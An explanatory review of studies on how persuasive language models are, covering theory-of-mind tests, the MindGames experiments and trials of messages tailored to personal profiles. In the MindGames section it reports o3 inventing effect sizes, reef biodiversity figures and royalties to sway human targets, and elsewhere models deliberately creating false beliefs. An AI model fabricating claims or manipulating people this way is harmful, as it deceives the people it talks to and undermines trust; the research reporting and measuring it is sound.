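A persuader has to predict how someone in a particular state of mind will respond. Researchers call the ability to describe what someone thinks or feels "literal theory of mind" and the ability to act on that knowledge "functional theory of mind."

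In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a literal and a functional test of theory of mind, using real conversations from counselling, emotional support and an experiment in which one person asked another to give to charity. In the literal test, a model read an excerpt and chose which of four statements described the person's mental state, such as what the client wanted. In the functional test, it received a description of the person's mental state without the conversation and chose which of four continuations had really followed. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

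On the counselling conversations, GPT-5 was right about mental states 93% of the time and about what came next 15% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 93% and 6%. Most of the other models showed a similar gap, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 98% and 83%.

A score of 6% is much worse than guessing, so something about the wrong answers must have led the models to choose them. GPT-4o wrote those answers to resemble the real continuation, and another model may have judged them more natural than the client's real words. When the researchers replaced them with excerpts from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's score rose from 15% to 95%. The professional checkers also had more trouble recognising the real continuation than rejecting the invented ones. After their review, the team kept only 523 of 1,000 forecasting questions.

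A counsellor answered all 20 questions in a sample correctly, which suggests that the profiles contain enough information to answer them. A co-author with experience of assessing such conversations got 16 right, as did the best model, Gemini 3 Pro. These results are weak evidence for the "stark human-AI capability gap" that Yadav and colleagues describe, because the 20 questions came from one type of conversation and the best model tied with one of the two experts.

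The test is also harder than real persuasion, because a persuader can refer back to the conversation. When the researchers gave the models the full conversation for a sample of 100 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 28% to 65%. GPT-5 still scored below 25%, so missing context doesn't fully explain its low score.

### MindGames

In DialToM, a model chooses between answers. Moore and colleagues instead had models and people try to persuade a target in a game called MindGames. The persuader and target discuss three policy proposals, and the persuader tries to get the target to choose a particular one. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target doesn't know four of them.

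In the paper's main example, the proposals are about LLMs and differ in their effects on safety, development speed and public trust. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target initially prefers C. The target likes all three attributes, so a proposal gains a point for each one it increases and loses a point for each one it decreases. The starting scores below are illustrative but follow the game's rules.

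| What the target has learned so far | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, because a tie changes nothing |
| C also makes LLMs less safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| B also speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins by revealing only the facts about A and C. Revealing only the favorable facts about A isn't enough, and revealing everything loses the game. The revealed facts are all true, but a target who chooses A has been steered away from B, which suits it better.

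To pick the right facts, the persuader needs to know what the target values and what it has already heard. The persuader's screen shows this information in revealed games, but in hidden games the persuader has to ask for it or infer it.

Random disclosure rarely works. Of the nine facts, two help the persuader, two hurt and five make no difference. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, it wins only by including both helpful facts and avoiding both harmful ones:

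P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The term (7/9)ⁿ is the chance of never drawing a harmful fact. The bracketed term is the chance of drawing both helpful facts when every draw comes from the other seven. With six draws these are 0.221 and 0.340, and their product is 7.5%, the highest for any number of draws.

### A target that only answers questions

In Experiment 1, the target was a bot that always chose the proposal with the highest score. GPT-4o checked whether each incoming message revealed a fact or asked a question, and the bot then sent a scripted reply. The bot truthfully answered questions about its information and preferences but never volunteered anything. Only new facts could change its choice.

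The AI persuader was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. It won 65% of the revealed games, where the information was shown to the persuader, but only 6% of the hidden ones, where the persuader had to find it out. The 6% rate is no better than random disclosure. In about 200 games of each kind, 124 people won 22% of the revealed games and 29% of the hidden ones.

The messages help to explain this. In hidden games, people asked an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3. In one published game, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust, but the bot had been assigned values against both. o3 checked the bot's values only in its fourth message, when it could no longer take the facts back. It then invented sizes for the effects, such as a ten-point swing in safety. The game doesn't include effect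 sizes, and the bot ignored them.

An older model had shown the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message of a hidden game, while people revealed 0.5. Hinting that the model might want to ask about preferences didn't improve its results. Showing it a complete winning game raised its success rate from about 20% to 60%, and making it choose on every turn between asking and revealing raised the rate to 80%. Each variation of the instructions had only 20 games, but the large gains suggest that o1-preview could use the answers once it had them, and lost mostly because it didn't ask.

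Moore and colleagues say a persuader has to get the target to reveal what it knows and wants, then work out which facts will change the target's choice. They think o3 is better than people at the second step but fails at the first.

### The same game with people

In Experiment 2, people replaced the bot as targets. Each target was given a set of values to act on, such as liking safety and disliking fast development, and could earn a $1 bonus by making the best choice for someone with those values. In Experiment 3, targets answered a survey about the topics and then chose according to their own views. In the revealed games of Experiment 3, the persuader could see the target's relevant survey answers.

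The table gives each persuader's success rate, with the number of games in brackets.

| Target | Persuader | Hidden games | Revealed games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% (about 200) | 65% (about 200) |
| Rational bot | Humans | 29% (202) | 22% (199) |
| People in assigned roles | o3 | 51% (43) | 66% (35) |
| People in assigned roles | Humans | 34% (44) | 35% (62) |
| People with their own views | o3 | 43% (23) | 94% (18) |
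| People with their own views | Humans | 37% (57) | 54% (48) |

With human targets, o3 did better than human persuaders in revealed games, but its lead in hidden games was too small to distinguish from chance. In hidden games, o3 went from asking an average of 4.7 questions with the bot to 0.4 with people in assigned roles and 0.6 with people expressing their own views. Human persuaders also asked fewer questions, averaging 1.6 and 1.3 in those two conditions.

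Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen if it had received the same facts as the people in assigned roles. In hidden games, both o3 and the human persuaders would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time, so the people must have responded to something that the bot couldn't.

Some of this was ordinary cooperation. A person might ask "Which option should I pick to maximize environmental benefits?", revealing a preference before anyone asked about it. When two proposals tied, the bot kept its earlier choice, but a person could agree to the persuader's proposal without losing anything. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the explanation, since 19% of the targets' choices were better by their assigned values than the bot's would have been, and almost none were worse. Message length doesn't explain o3's lead either, because longer messages were associated with less success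 in these games.

People could also respond to claims that went beyond the nine facts. In one conversation about ocean energy, a target with their own views told o3 that ocean health was most important. o3 replied that reefs around proposal B's turbines would raise local biodiversity by at least 20%. It later added that coastal towns would receive a 2% royalty on electricity sales, and the target chose B. The game specifies only whether a proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect energy production, marine health and coastal income, so o3 had made up the reefs and the royalty.

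### Whether o3 persuaded without theory of mind

Moore and colleagues conclude from these results that persuasion can be effective without explicit reasoning about mental states, for instance through rhetoric. At the least, a model that failed a demanding test of planning theory of mind persuaded people about as well as other people did, so a developer couldn't treat a low score on such a test as evidence that a model is a weak persuader.

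It is less clear that o3 ignored the minds of the people it persuaded. In the ocean conversation, the target named a priority and o3 immediately built an argument around it. The transcript is compatible with two explanations. The word "oceans" may simply have prompted stock arguments about reefs, which would be associative theory of mind, or o3 may have formed some picture of what this person cared about and what would change their choice.

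The comparison with the bot's choices doesn't settle whether persuasion depends on theory of mind, because the human persuaders did just as badly. People could plan around a target's mind in Experiment 1, but they may not have needed to with human targets, and the same could be true of a model. A more direct test would compare o3 as it normally plays with a version that can't see the target's replies. If both won equally often, o3's success could hardly depend on reading the person.

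o3's failure with the bot also has several possible explanations. Moore and colleagues mention trouble with planning several steps ahead or keeping track of information, and the bot's unnatural behaviour. Another possible reason is that LLMs learn largely from conversations in which people offer relevant information without being asked. The bot could also miss disclosures. In a check of 74 messages from all three experiments, GPT-4o missed the disclosure in 8 of the 34 messages that contained one. But human persuaders faced the same bot and still won far more of the hidden games, so its flaws probably don't explain the whole difference.

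### Exclusions and small samples

The experiments with people are much less precise than the one with the bot. Games counted only if the target's initial choice was the best one for their values, given what they knew at the time. This excluded 182 of the 366 completed games in the assigned-role experiment. In the experiment with people's own views, it excluded 224 of 370, including 75% of o3's games and 49% of the human persuaders'. Persuaders couldn't have influenced the initial choice, because it came before the conversation, but the uneven exclusions may mean that o3 and the human persuaders had different kinds of targets in the games that counted.

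o3's 94% success rate in Experiment 3 represents 17 wins in 18 games, and its 43% represents 10 in 23. Simple 95% confidence intervals run from about 74% to 99% and from about 26% to 63%. Allowing for people who played more than once would probably widen them. When Moore and colleagues put the excluded games back, o3's lead over human persuaders in revealed games held up, but the difference between its own hidden and revealed games was no longer statistically significant.

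There was also no control group. The researchers compared every success rate with the 7.5% that random disclosure would achieve, but that figure applies to a bot that never changes its choice without new facts. A person who chose again at random would pick the persuader's proposal a third of the time, and human persuaders succeeded with 34% and 35% of the people in assigned roles. The comparison between o3 and human persuaders doesn't have this problem, since neither had a control group, but it can't show how much effect either had.

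### Later models

By late 2026, o3 was several generations old. Two studies with the newer GPT-5 suggest that some of the older models' weaknesses have shrunk.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used economic games in which a player has to anticipate an opponent. In one, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that took account of how the employee would react to its choices. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as human players. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it did better than people, adjusting to opponents that reasoned at different depths. GPT-5 had to infer each opponent's strategy from the opponent's moves, so it can evidently learn something about a hidden opponent, although it didn't have to think of a question to ask.

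A higher score in these games doesn't always come from better predictions. The researchers instructed some of the older models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8 points per round, and it predicted the employer correctly more often than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved, from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than a coin toss.

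*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could change beliefs through actions. In a typical task, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria, believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is at reception. The model can create this false belief, which is like the one in the Sally story, by taking Olivia and the laptop to the break room, sending her to the cafeteria, and then moving the laptop to reception while she can't see it.

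On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded 80% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48% and human participants 55%. The participants had first passed two simple practice tasks. The models and the people all succeeded more often at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign for safety, although the difference was much smaller for GPT-5 than for most other models.

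The study also shows why question-and-answer tests can be a poor guide to what a model can do. GPT-5 arranged the beliefs in 74 of the false-belief tasks but got a matching set of questions about beliefs wrong, and in 62 others it answered the questions correctly but couldn't arrange the beliefs. Models also did better on puzzles set in a hotel than on equivalent ones set at a wedding reception. People's results varied less between settings, so models may still depend somewhat on how a story is worded.

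These tasks resemble revealed games more than hidden ones. The characters go wherever the model sends them and believe only what they have seen, so the model never has to discover what anyone thinks. GPT-5's success shows that it can compute how events will change a belief, but not whether a current model would ask the right questions of someone who volunteers no information.

### What this implies for a system with a profile

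Giving o3 the bot's knowledge and values raised its success rate by 59 percentage points. If profiles of real people had the same effect, any company could gain a large advantage by connecting its customer database to a model.

But few profiles contain the right information. In revealed games, the persuader learned exactly what the target valued in the decision at hand, and when the target was the bot or a role-player, it also learned which facts the target had. A database might instead contain a person's age, party and favourite shops. A record of what someone has said on the same subject comes closer to the revealed condition.

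A profile should also matter less when people are forthcoming. Among people in assigned roles, o3 won 66% of revealed games and 51% of hidden ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many targets probably told o3 what the screen would otherwise have shown. The gap was larger among people with their own views, but that result weakened when the excluded games were added back. Advance information may be most useful with guarded people, or in a single message, where the persuader can't ask questions.

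Human persuaders gained little or nothing from the same information. Their success rate went from 29% to 22% with the bot and from 34% to 35% with people in assigned roles. Among people with their own views, it rose from 37% to 54%, but that could be due to chance. The human persuaders had more facts than they could easily combine, while o3 combined them well. Data that a human salesperson would barely use might therefore be more useful to a model.

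An operator who has no profile of the target could also make the model ask the target questions. When o1-preview had to decide on every turn whether to ask a question or reveal information, its success rate in games that hid the target's mental state rose from about 20% to 80%. This was slightly higher than the 78% it achieved when it could see the target's mental state from the start.

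## What tailoring to a known profile adds

Most real profiles are much less informative than the one o3 received in MindGames. They might contain a person's age, education and political party, or a rough estimate of their personality. Since 2024, several experiments have tested whether giving an LLM this kind of profile makes it more persuasive, and the results conflict.

### When targeting can help

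Tailoring to a profile helps only if different people respond best to different messages and the profile reveals which message suits whom. Write eᵢ(m) for the number of points by which message m moves person i. The most that targeting can add is then:

gain = average over people of [max over m of eᵢ(m)] − max over m of [average over people of eᵢ(m)]

In words, it is the average effect when each person gets their own best message, minus the average effect of the best single message.

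Suppose a campaign for a new tram line has two messages. Message A promises shorter journeys and message B promises cleaner air. Half the town's voters commute and the other half are retired. The table gives invented effects in points.

| Who gets which message | Commuters | Retired people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to everyone | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| B to everyone | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Each group's better message | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
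| Each group's worse message | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

The best single message is A, which moves voters by 5 points on average. Perfect targeting moves them by 5.5, a gain of 0.5 points. The gain is small because only the retired voters get a different message, and A already worked fairly well on them.

Profiles also contain mistakes. If the campaign classifies each voter correctly with probability p, the average effect is:

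½[6p + 3(1 − p)] + ½[5p + 4(1 − p)] = 3.5 + 2p

If the profile is right 90% of the time, voters move by 5.3 points. At 75%, they move by 5, the same as if everyone had received A. Below 75%, the campaign would do better to ignore the profile and send everyone A. Wrongly sending B to one commuter loses 3 points, which cancels the gain from correctly sending B to three retired people. Real profiles can easily be this inaccurate. The Llama model that inferred personal details from anonymised chat logs misidentified half the women as men.

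The same message can also work best for everyone even when some voters are much easier to persuade than others. Suppose message A moved commuters by 6 points and retired people by 2, while message B moved them by 5 and 1. Commuters would be much easier to persuade, but A would be the better message for both groups. The campaign could use the profile to decide whom to contact, but not what to say. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite research suggesting that political messages often sway people of different backgrounds in broadly similar ways. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), an overview of the research, also concludes that microtargeted messages rarely do better than the single most persuasive message.

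Some experiments compare how people respond to a message written for their kind of person with how they respond to one written for another kind. In the tram example, the difference is 5.5 − 3.5 = 2 points, four times what the campaign would gain by targeting. This comparison can show a clear effect of matching even where a campaign would do almost as well with one good message.

### Adverts matched to personality

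*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. In the simplest, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone adverts for opposite personalities, such as one for an enthusiastic extravert and one for someone reserved and quiet. The 120 participants used a slider to show which advert in each pair they found more effective, then took a personality test.

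For each standard deviation higher that people scored on extraversion, their preference for the advert aimed at extraverts rose by 0.40 standard deviations. The figures for openness and conscientiousness were 0.36 and 0.29, but matching on agreeableness made no reliable difference. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 471 people, the effects were smaller, at 0.29 for extraversion, 0.16 for openness and 0.20 for conscientiousness. They told some of these participants that an AI had written the adverts, and others that it had also tailored them to particular personalities. Neither disclosure measurably weakened the effect.

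Matching didn't work for every kind of message. In an experiment with 192 people, appeals for action on climate change that invoked loyalty, fairness or authority did better with people who held those moral values, but appeals that invoked purity or care did not. When ChatGPT tailored messages about exercise to whether people focus on achieving good outcomes or avoiding bad ones, the tailoring showed no reliable benefit.

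The results were also weaker for money than for ratings. In one experiment, participants saw several iPhone adverts and said what they would pay for the phone in each. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion said they would pay about $33 more for the phone in the advert aimed at extraverts. But participants could compare the adverts, which people can seldom do in ordinary life. In a stricter test, 320 people each saw only one iPhone advert and one climate speech. They still rated a message as more effective if it matched their personality or politics, but the match had no reliable effect on what they would pay or donate.

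Six of the seven experiments compared messages written for different kinds of people, so they measured something closer to the 2-point difference in the tram example than to the 0.5-point gain. The last one also included generic adverts. Matz and colleagues already had personality scores for its 297 participants, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an advert for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike trainers, aimed at the trait on which the person was furthest from average. They used one trait because ChatGPT, when given a fuller profile, tended to address the traits one after another instead of combining them. They conclude from the whole series that personalised messages are more influential than non-personalised ones, but most of their evidence is as much about the harm of a bad match as the benefit of a good one.

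In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) reach a similar conclusion about political adverts matched to personality. They also warn that combining generative AI with automatic personality inference could produce a "manipulation machine" that needs no human input.

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) compared adverts written by an LLM with adverts written by human experts. In one experiment, the adverts were tailored to particular personality traits, and the 400 participants chose the LLM's about half the time (51.1%). In a separate experiment with 800 people, the adverts used general techniques, such as appeals to authority or to what other people do, and participants preferred the LLM's 59.1% of the time. The experiments differed in other ways too, so they don't show that general appeals work better than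 tailored ones. They do suggest that an LLM can have an advantage over human writers without knowing anything about the reader.

### Debates with and without a profile

The result people most often cite in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate online. Each participant argued one side of a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and either GPT-4 or another participant argued the other. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

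The debates lasted about ten minutes, with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. The researchers estimated how much each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the other side, compared with an ordinary human opponent:

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
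|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with a profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Odds are easy to misread, so suppose that half the people who debated an ordinary human ended up above a certain level of agreement. With the same starting views, about 55% of those who debated GPT-4 would do so if it had no profile of them, and about 64% if it had one. The often-quoted 64% therefore compares GPT-4 with a human opponent, while the profile itself accounts for the rise from 55% to 64%.

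The gain from adding a profile is less certain than the headline result. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and the difference between the versions had a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. On the topics people felt most strongly about, the advantage of GPT-4 with a profile over a human opponent was not distinguishable from chance.

Salvi and colleagues don't know how GPT-4 used the profile. Its replies had much the same style with or without it, including similar amounts of analytical and emotional language. They suspect that GPT-4 raised different issues that were likely to matter to the person, but they haven't confirmed this. The same information didn't make human opponents detectably more persuasive. They had only a few minutes to read it, work out what it implied and write an argument.

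Participants also tended to become more committed to the side they were defending, except when their opponent was GPT-4 with access to their profile. Part of GPT-4's effect in those debates therefore came from preventing this shift.

### Political messages with right and wrong profiles

Hackenburg and Margetts ran a much larger experiment, with 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote each person in the treatment groups a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. Some people received a generic message, written without any information about them. Others received a message tailored to between one and nine facts about them, from a list of ten that included age, occupation, religion and party. Another group received messages tailored to the wrong facts.

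The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved people, compared with a control group that read nothing. The last row gives more weight to the more precise estimates.

| Issue | Generic | Correct profile | Wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
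| Average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than the generic ones, though the difference could be due to chance. The p-value of 0.226 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −3.6 to +0.8 points, so tailoring is unlikely to add more than about one point for these issues and this version of GPT-4.

Perfect targeting would do at least as well as the best single message, because a persuader who knew what worked on each person could always send that one message to everybody. Yet on China and NATO, the tailored messages did significantly worse than the generic ones. GPT-4's tailored messages must have used arguments or a tone that suited people less well than those in its generic messages.

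On NATO, messages tailored to correct profiles did far better than those tailored to wrong ones, so the facts clearly changed how well a message fitted the reader. But the generic message did better than either, so tailoring would have looked successful only if the experiment had left that message out. On digital privacy, tailored messages seemed to do better than generic ones, but they worked just as well with the wrong facts. Any advantage must have come from chance or from the different instructions, not from knowing the reader.

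Extra facts didn't help much either. Each one was associated with a change of 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero, and no single fact was more useful than the others. But the tailored messages were more persuasive to people aged 46 or over than to younger people.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The strongest arguments on these issues may be the ones that appeal to almost everybody. GPT-4 may also have modeled the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately. Or it may have captured a group's average view but written to a stereotype, treating all members alike when even two Democrats of the same age can care about different things.

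Teeny and Matz objected that the experiment didn't rule out a benefit from AI personalisation. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested only one model with one set of instructions, and they expected later experiments to find advantages.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, added conversation to the comparison. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 people and another on politics in schools with 1,819. In both, GPT-4 argued against the person's existing view in one of four ways:

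- **Generic message:** GPT-4 wrote a single message without using any information about the person.
- **Microtargeted message:** GPT-4 tailored a single message to the person's views and background, including religion, income, occupation and party.
- **Direct persuasion:** GPT-4 had the same information and argued with the person over six turns.
- **Motivational interview:** GPT-4 had the same information but asked questions over six turns, trying to draw out the person's own reasons for changing their mind.

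The generic message, the microtargeted message and direct persuasion all had similar effects, although the researchers had expected the effects to increase in that order. Overall, effects averaged about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration.

The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they rule out a large benefit from tailoring but not a gain of half a point, like the one in the tram example. A gain that small would still be worthwhile for a campaign that can tailor messages at almost no cost.

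Argyle and colleagues also looked separately at people who started with liberal, conservative or neutral views. Some of these groups were easier to persuade than others, but within each group the four approaches worked about equally well. This resembles the version of the tram example in which commuters are easier to persuade but the same message is best for everybody.

Both conversational versions of GPT-4 had a profile of the person they were talking to, so the design can't show whether the profile helps in conversation or separate its effect from that of the conversation itself.

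### Donations and adverts in real feeds

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations of real money. Participants read six short posts for six real cancer research charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three contained a generic post, one tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to the opposite profile. An older, religious, conservative man might therefore see an appeal meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

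In an experiment with 658 participants, students and graduates trained in behavioural science wrote the human posts. Personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones, and posts with a false profile raised less. The researchers then recruited 642 new participants and had ordinary Americans write posts for people like themselves, with a $10 prize for those who wrote the most successful ones. Personalised posts then received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for those with a false profile.

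The difference between 13.7% and 11.1% of 10 cents is about a quarter of a cent. All six charities were competing for the same 10 cents, so money gained by a personalised post could have come from another post. The experiment therefore shows that tailoring can affect which charity people choose, but not that it increases their total giving.

The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first, so better tailoring by the AI can't explain the gain. The gain may have come from the new human writers or the new participants, or partly from chance. Participants' ratings in the second experiment suggest that the AI posts gained little from personalisation. GPT-4.5's generic posts scored 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its personalised posts 4.93, and its falsely personalised posts only 4.55. For human posts, the ratings hardly depended on the profile, perhaps because the human writers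 tailored less strongly.

False profiles had less consistent effects on donations. They reduced donations in the first experiment, but in the second, falsely personalised posts raised about as much as generic ones. The false profiles completely reversed each person's age, gender, politics and religion, and real errors would usually be less extreme.

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) studied tailored adverts outside the laboratory in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaMA 3.1 to write adverts for four demographic groups and paid to run them on Meta's platforms. The models adapted the tone, introduced themes likely to interest the group, or emphasised different parts of the source material.

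None of this significantly increased engagement compared with adverts that weren't personalised, and some strategies reduced it for some groups. Survey ratings of the adverts' appeal sometimes didn't match how people responded to them in their feeds. Many experiments rely on ratings, so their results need to be treated with caution. Engagement is also an imperfect measure, because an advert can change someone's mind without getting a click.

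Meta's delivery system complicates the comparison by choosing who sees each advert. Tailoring the text shifted delivery towards the intended group by up to 8%, even though the researchers hadn't asked Meta to target that group. A model that tailors a message can therefore also influence who receives it. The platform may also show a generic advert to people who are already receptive to it, and tailoring would then add less.

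### Advice that refers to the person's life

A financial adviser who knows a client's income and age can cite them as reasons for a recommendation, as well as use them to guess what the client might like to hear. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested this with 240 American investors. Participants ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers chose them so that any ranking was defensible.

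The researchers decided in advance which of the six possible rankings GPT-5.4 would argue for, without regard to the participant's views or circumstances. For half the participants, the model adapted its style to their personality, for instance by using more exclamation marks with extraverts. For half of all participants, chosen independently of the first half, it adapted the content by connecting every reply to at least one fact about their work, age, home or income. It used the same evidence about the companies in every version.

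Tailoring the content had a clear effect on how participants ranked the companies. With tailored content, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. Tailoring the content also moved participants closer to the AI's ranking, by the equivalent of one extra swap of neighbouring companies for every four people. Adapting the style had no reliable effect after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

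Participants didn't find the tailored version more trustworthy, intelligent or likeable, or more likely to be right. They noticed the personalisation, though, and said the AI had influenced them more. The experiment could reliably detect only moderate differences, of about 0.37 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a small change in trust. Still, a company that monitored only its users' trust and satisfaction could easily miss an effect on their decisions.

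A personal reason can be a good one, since someone close to retirement may be right to prefer a steadier company. But here the researchers first assigned each person a ranking, and GPT-5.4 then used facts about that person to argue for it. It might have told a 60-year-old nurse why her stage of life favoured company A, and if the researchers had assigned her a different ranking, it would have used the same facts to argue for company C.

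Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each company. These ratings moved substantially towards the AI's ranking, but by the same amount with and without tailored content, so it is unclear how much tailoring would change what people did with their money. In an exploratory analysis, less experienced investors seemed more susceptible to the AI's advice.

To study repeated use of an assistant, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot started each day with no information about them. Another group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about their personality, habits and life.

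As the days passed, all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful. Neither kind of personalisation made a detectable difference to these changes. People seem to have warmed to the chatbot because of repeated contact, not because it was personalised.

After the first conversation, personalisation made people report being less likely to follow the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations in the two personalised groups. The instructions to personalise may explain this drop better than the personal information does, because on the first day the chatbot with a memory had those instructions but no earlier conversations to draw on. Advice may also feel presumptuous when it comes from a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon. In the questionnaire group, the gap had roughly halved by the fifth day.

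The chatbot with a memory may have encouraged people to reveal more. Disclosures of personal information rose from day to day in every group, but faster in the group using this chatbot. However, people in that group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. If the effect holds up, memory could improve a profile both by keeping what people say and by leading them to say more.

The researchers also tested whether people had become too reliant on the chatbot, by having it suggest alternative uses for a household object. People with a personalised chatbot were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this finding was exploratory. Akbulut and colleagues weren't trying to change anyone's mind about a particular question, so their results show more about how people come to see a personalised assistant than about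 how persuasive it could be.

### Why the results differ

Even before LLMs, the evidence on microtargeting was mixed. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) describes a proposal by Teeny and colleagues that researchers ask when microtargeting works instead of whether it does. The experiments with LLMs suggest partial answers.

One is the strength of the generic message. In the debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, and without a profile it was not detectably more persuasive than an ordinary participant. A profile may have helped it choose which point to make in so little space. Hackenburg and Margetts gave it about 200 words, enough for several arguments, and its generic messages moved people by more than six points. When a model has room for most of the arguments that work, telling it to write for a particular kind of reader may make it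 leave some out.

The content of the profile matters too. Income, household and financial priorities bear directly on an investment, while age and party are only indirect evidence of what someone cares about. But content can't explain all the differences between the results, because GPT-4 seemed to benefit from six basic facts in the debates, while longer lists of facts added little in the political experiments.

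The instructions also differed in whether the model could mention the person's details. Hackenburg and Margetts, like Argyle and colleagues, told GPT-4 not to refer to them directly. Rahman and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to mention them in every reply. A model that can't mention the details can still change its emphasis and tone, but it can't easily say that an investment suits someone with two children and a modest income. Open use of a profile may be more persuasive for decisions about a person's own life, where the details are relevant, than for an issue like sanctions against China, where it might seem odd.

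The benefit of tailoring can depend on the topic. Almost everyone in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment already supported renewable energy, so no message about it had much effect. They describe earlier research in which Tappin and colleagues found a significant advantage for political microtargeting, but only on some issues. That team had tested messages in advance and used machine learning to work out which ones persuaded which people. GPT-4 had no such data and could tailor messages only from what it had learned in training. A campaign that tests its messages first could therefore do better than one that only gives a model a voter file.

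It is unclear whether a profile helps more in a conversation than in a single message. In a conversation, a persuader has more chances to use what it knows, and the other person can correct its mistakes. But the persuader can also ask questions, which makes a profile less necessary. Rahman and colleagues found a benefit from tailored content even though every version of GPT-5.4 already had the participant's ranking and the reasons for it. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation in political conversations had only a small effect compared with post-training and the instructions given to the model.

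## How persuasive AI conversation is and where its advantage comes from

Personal data can make a model more persuasive, but so can its size, training and instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared these four factors in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political positions. Participants could leave after two rounds of messages and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven rounds and nine minutes.

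The table shows how many points each change added to the persuasive effect. A reward model here is a second AI that picks the most promising of several draft replies.

| Change | Points added | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power to train the model | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Reward model, with open Llama models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
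| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Instructions to argue with information | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 8.5 |

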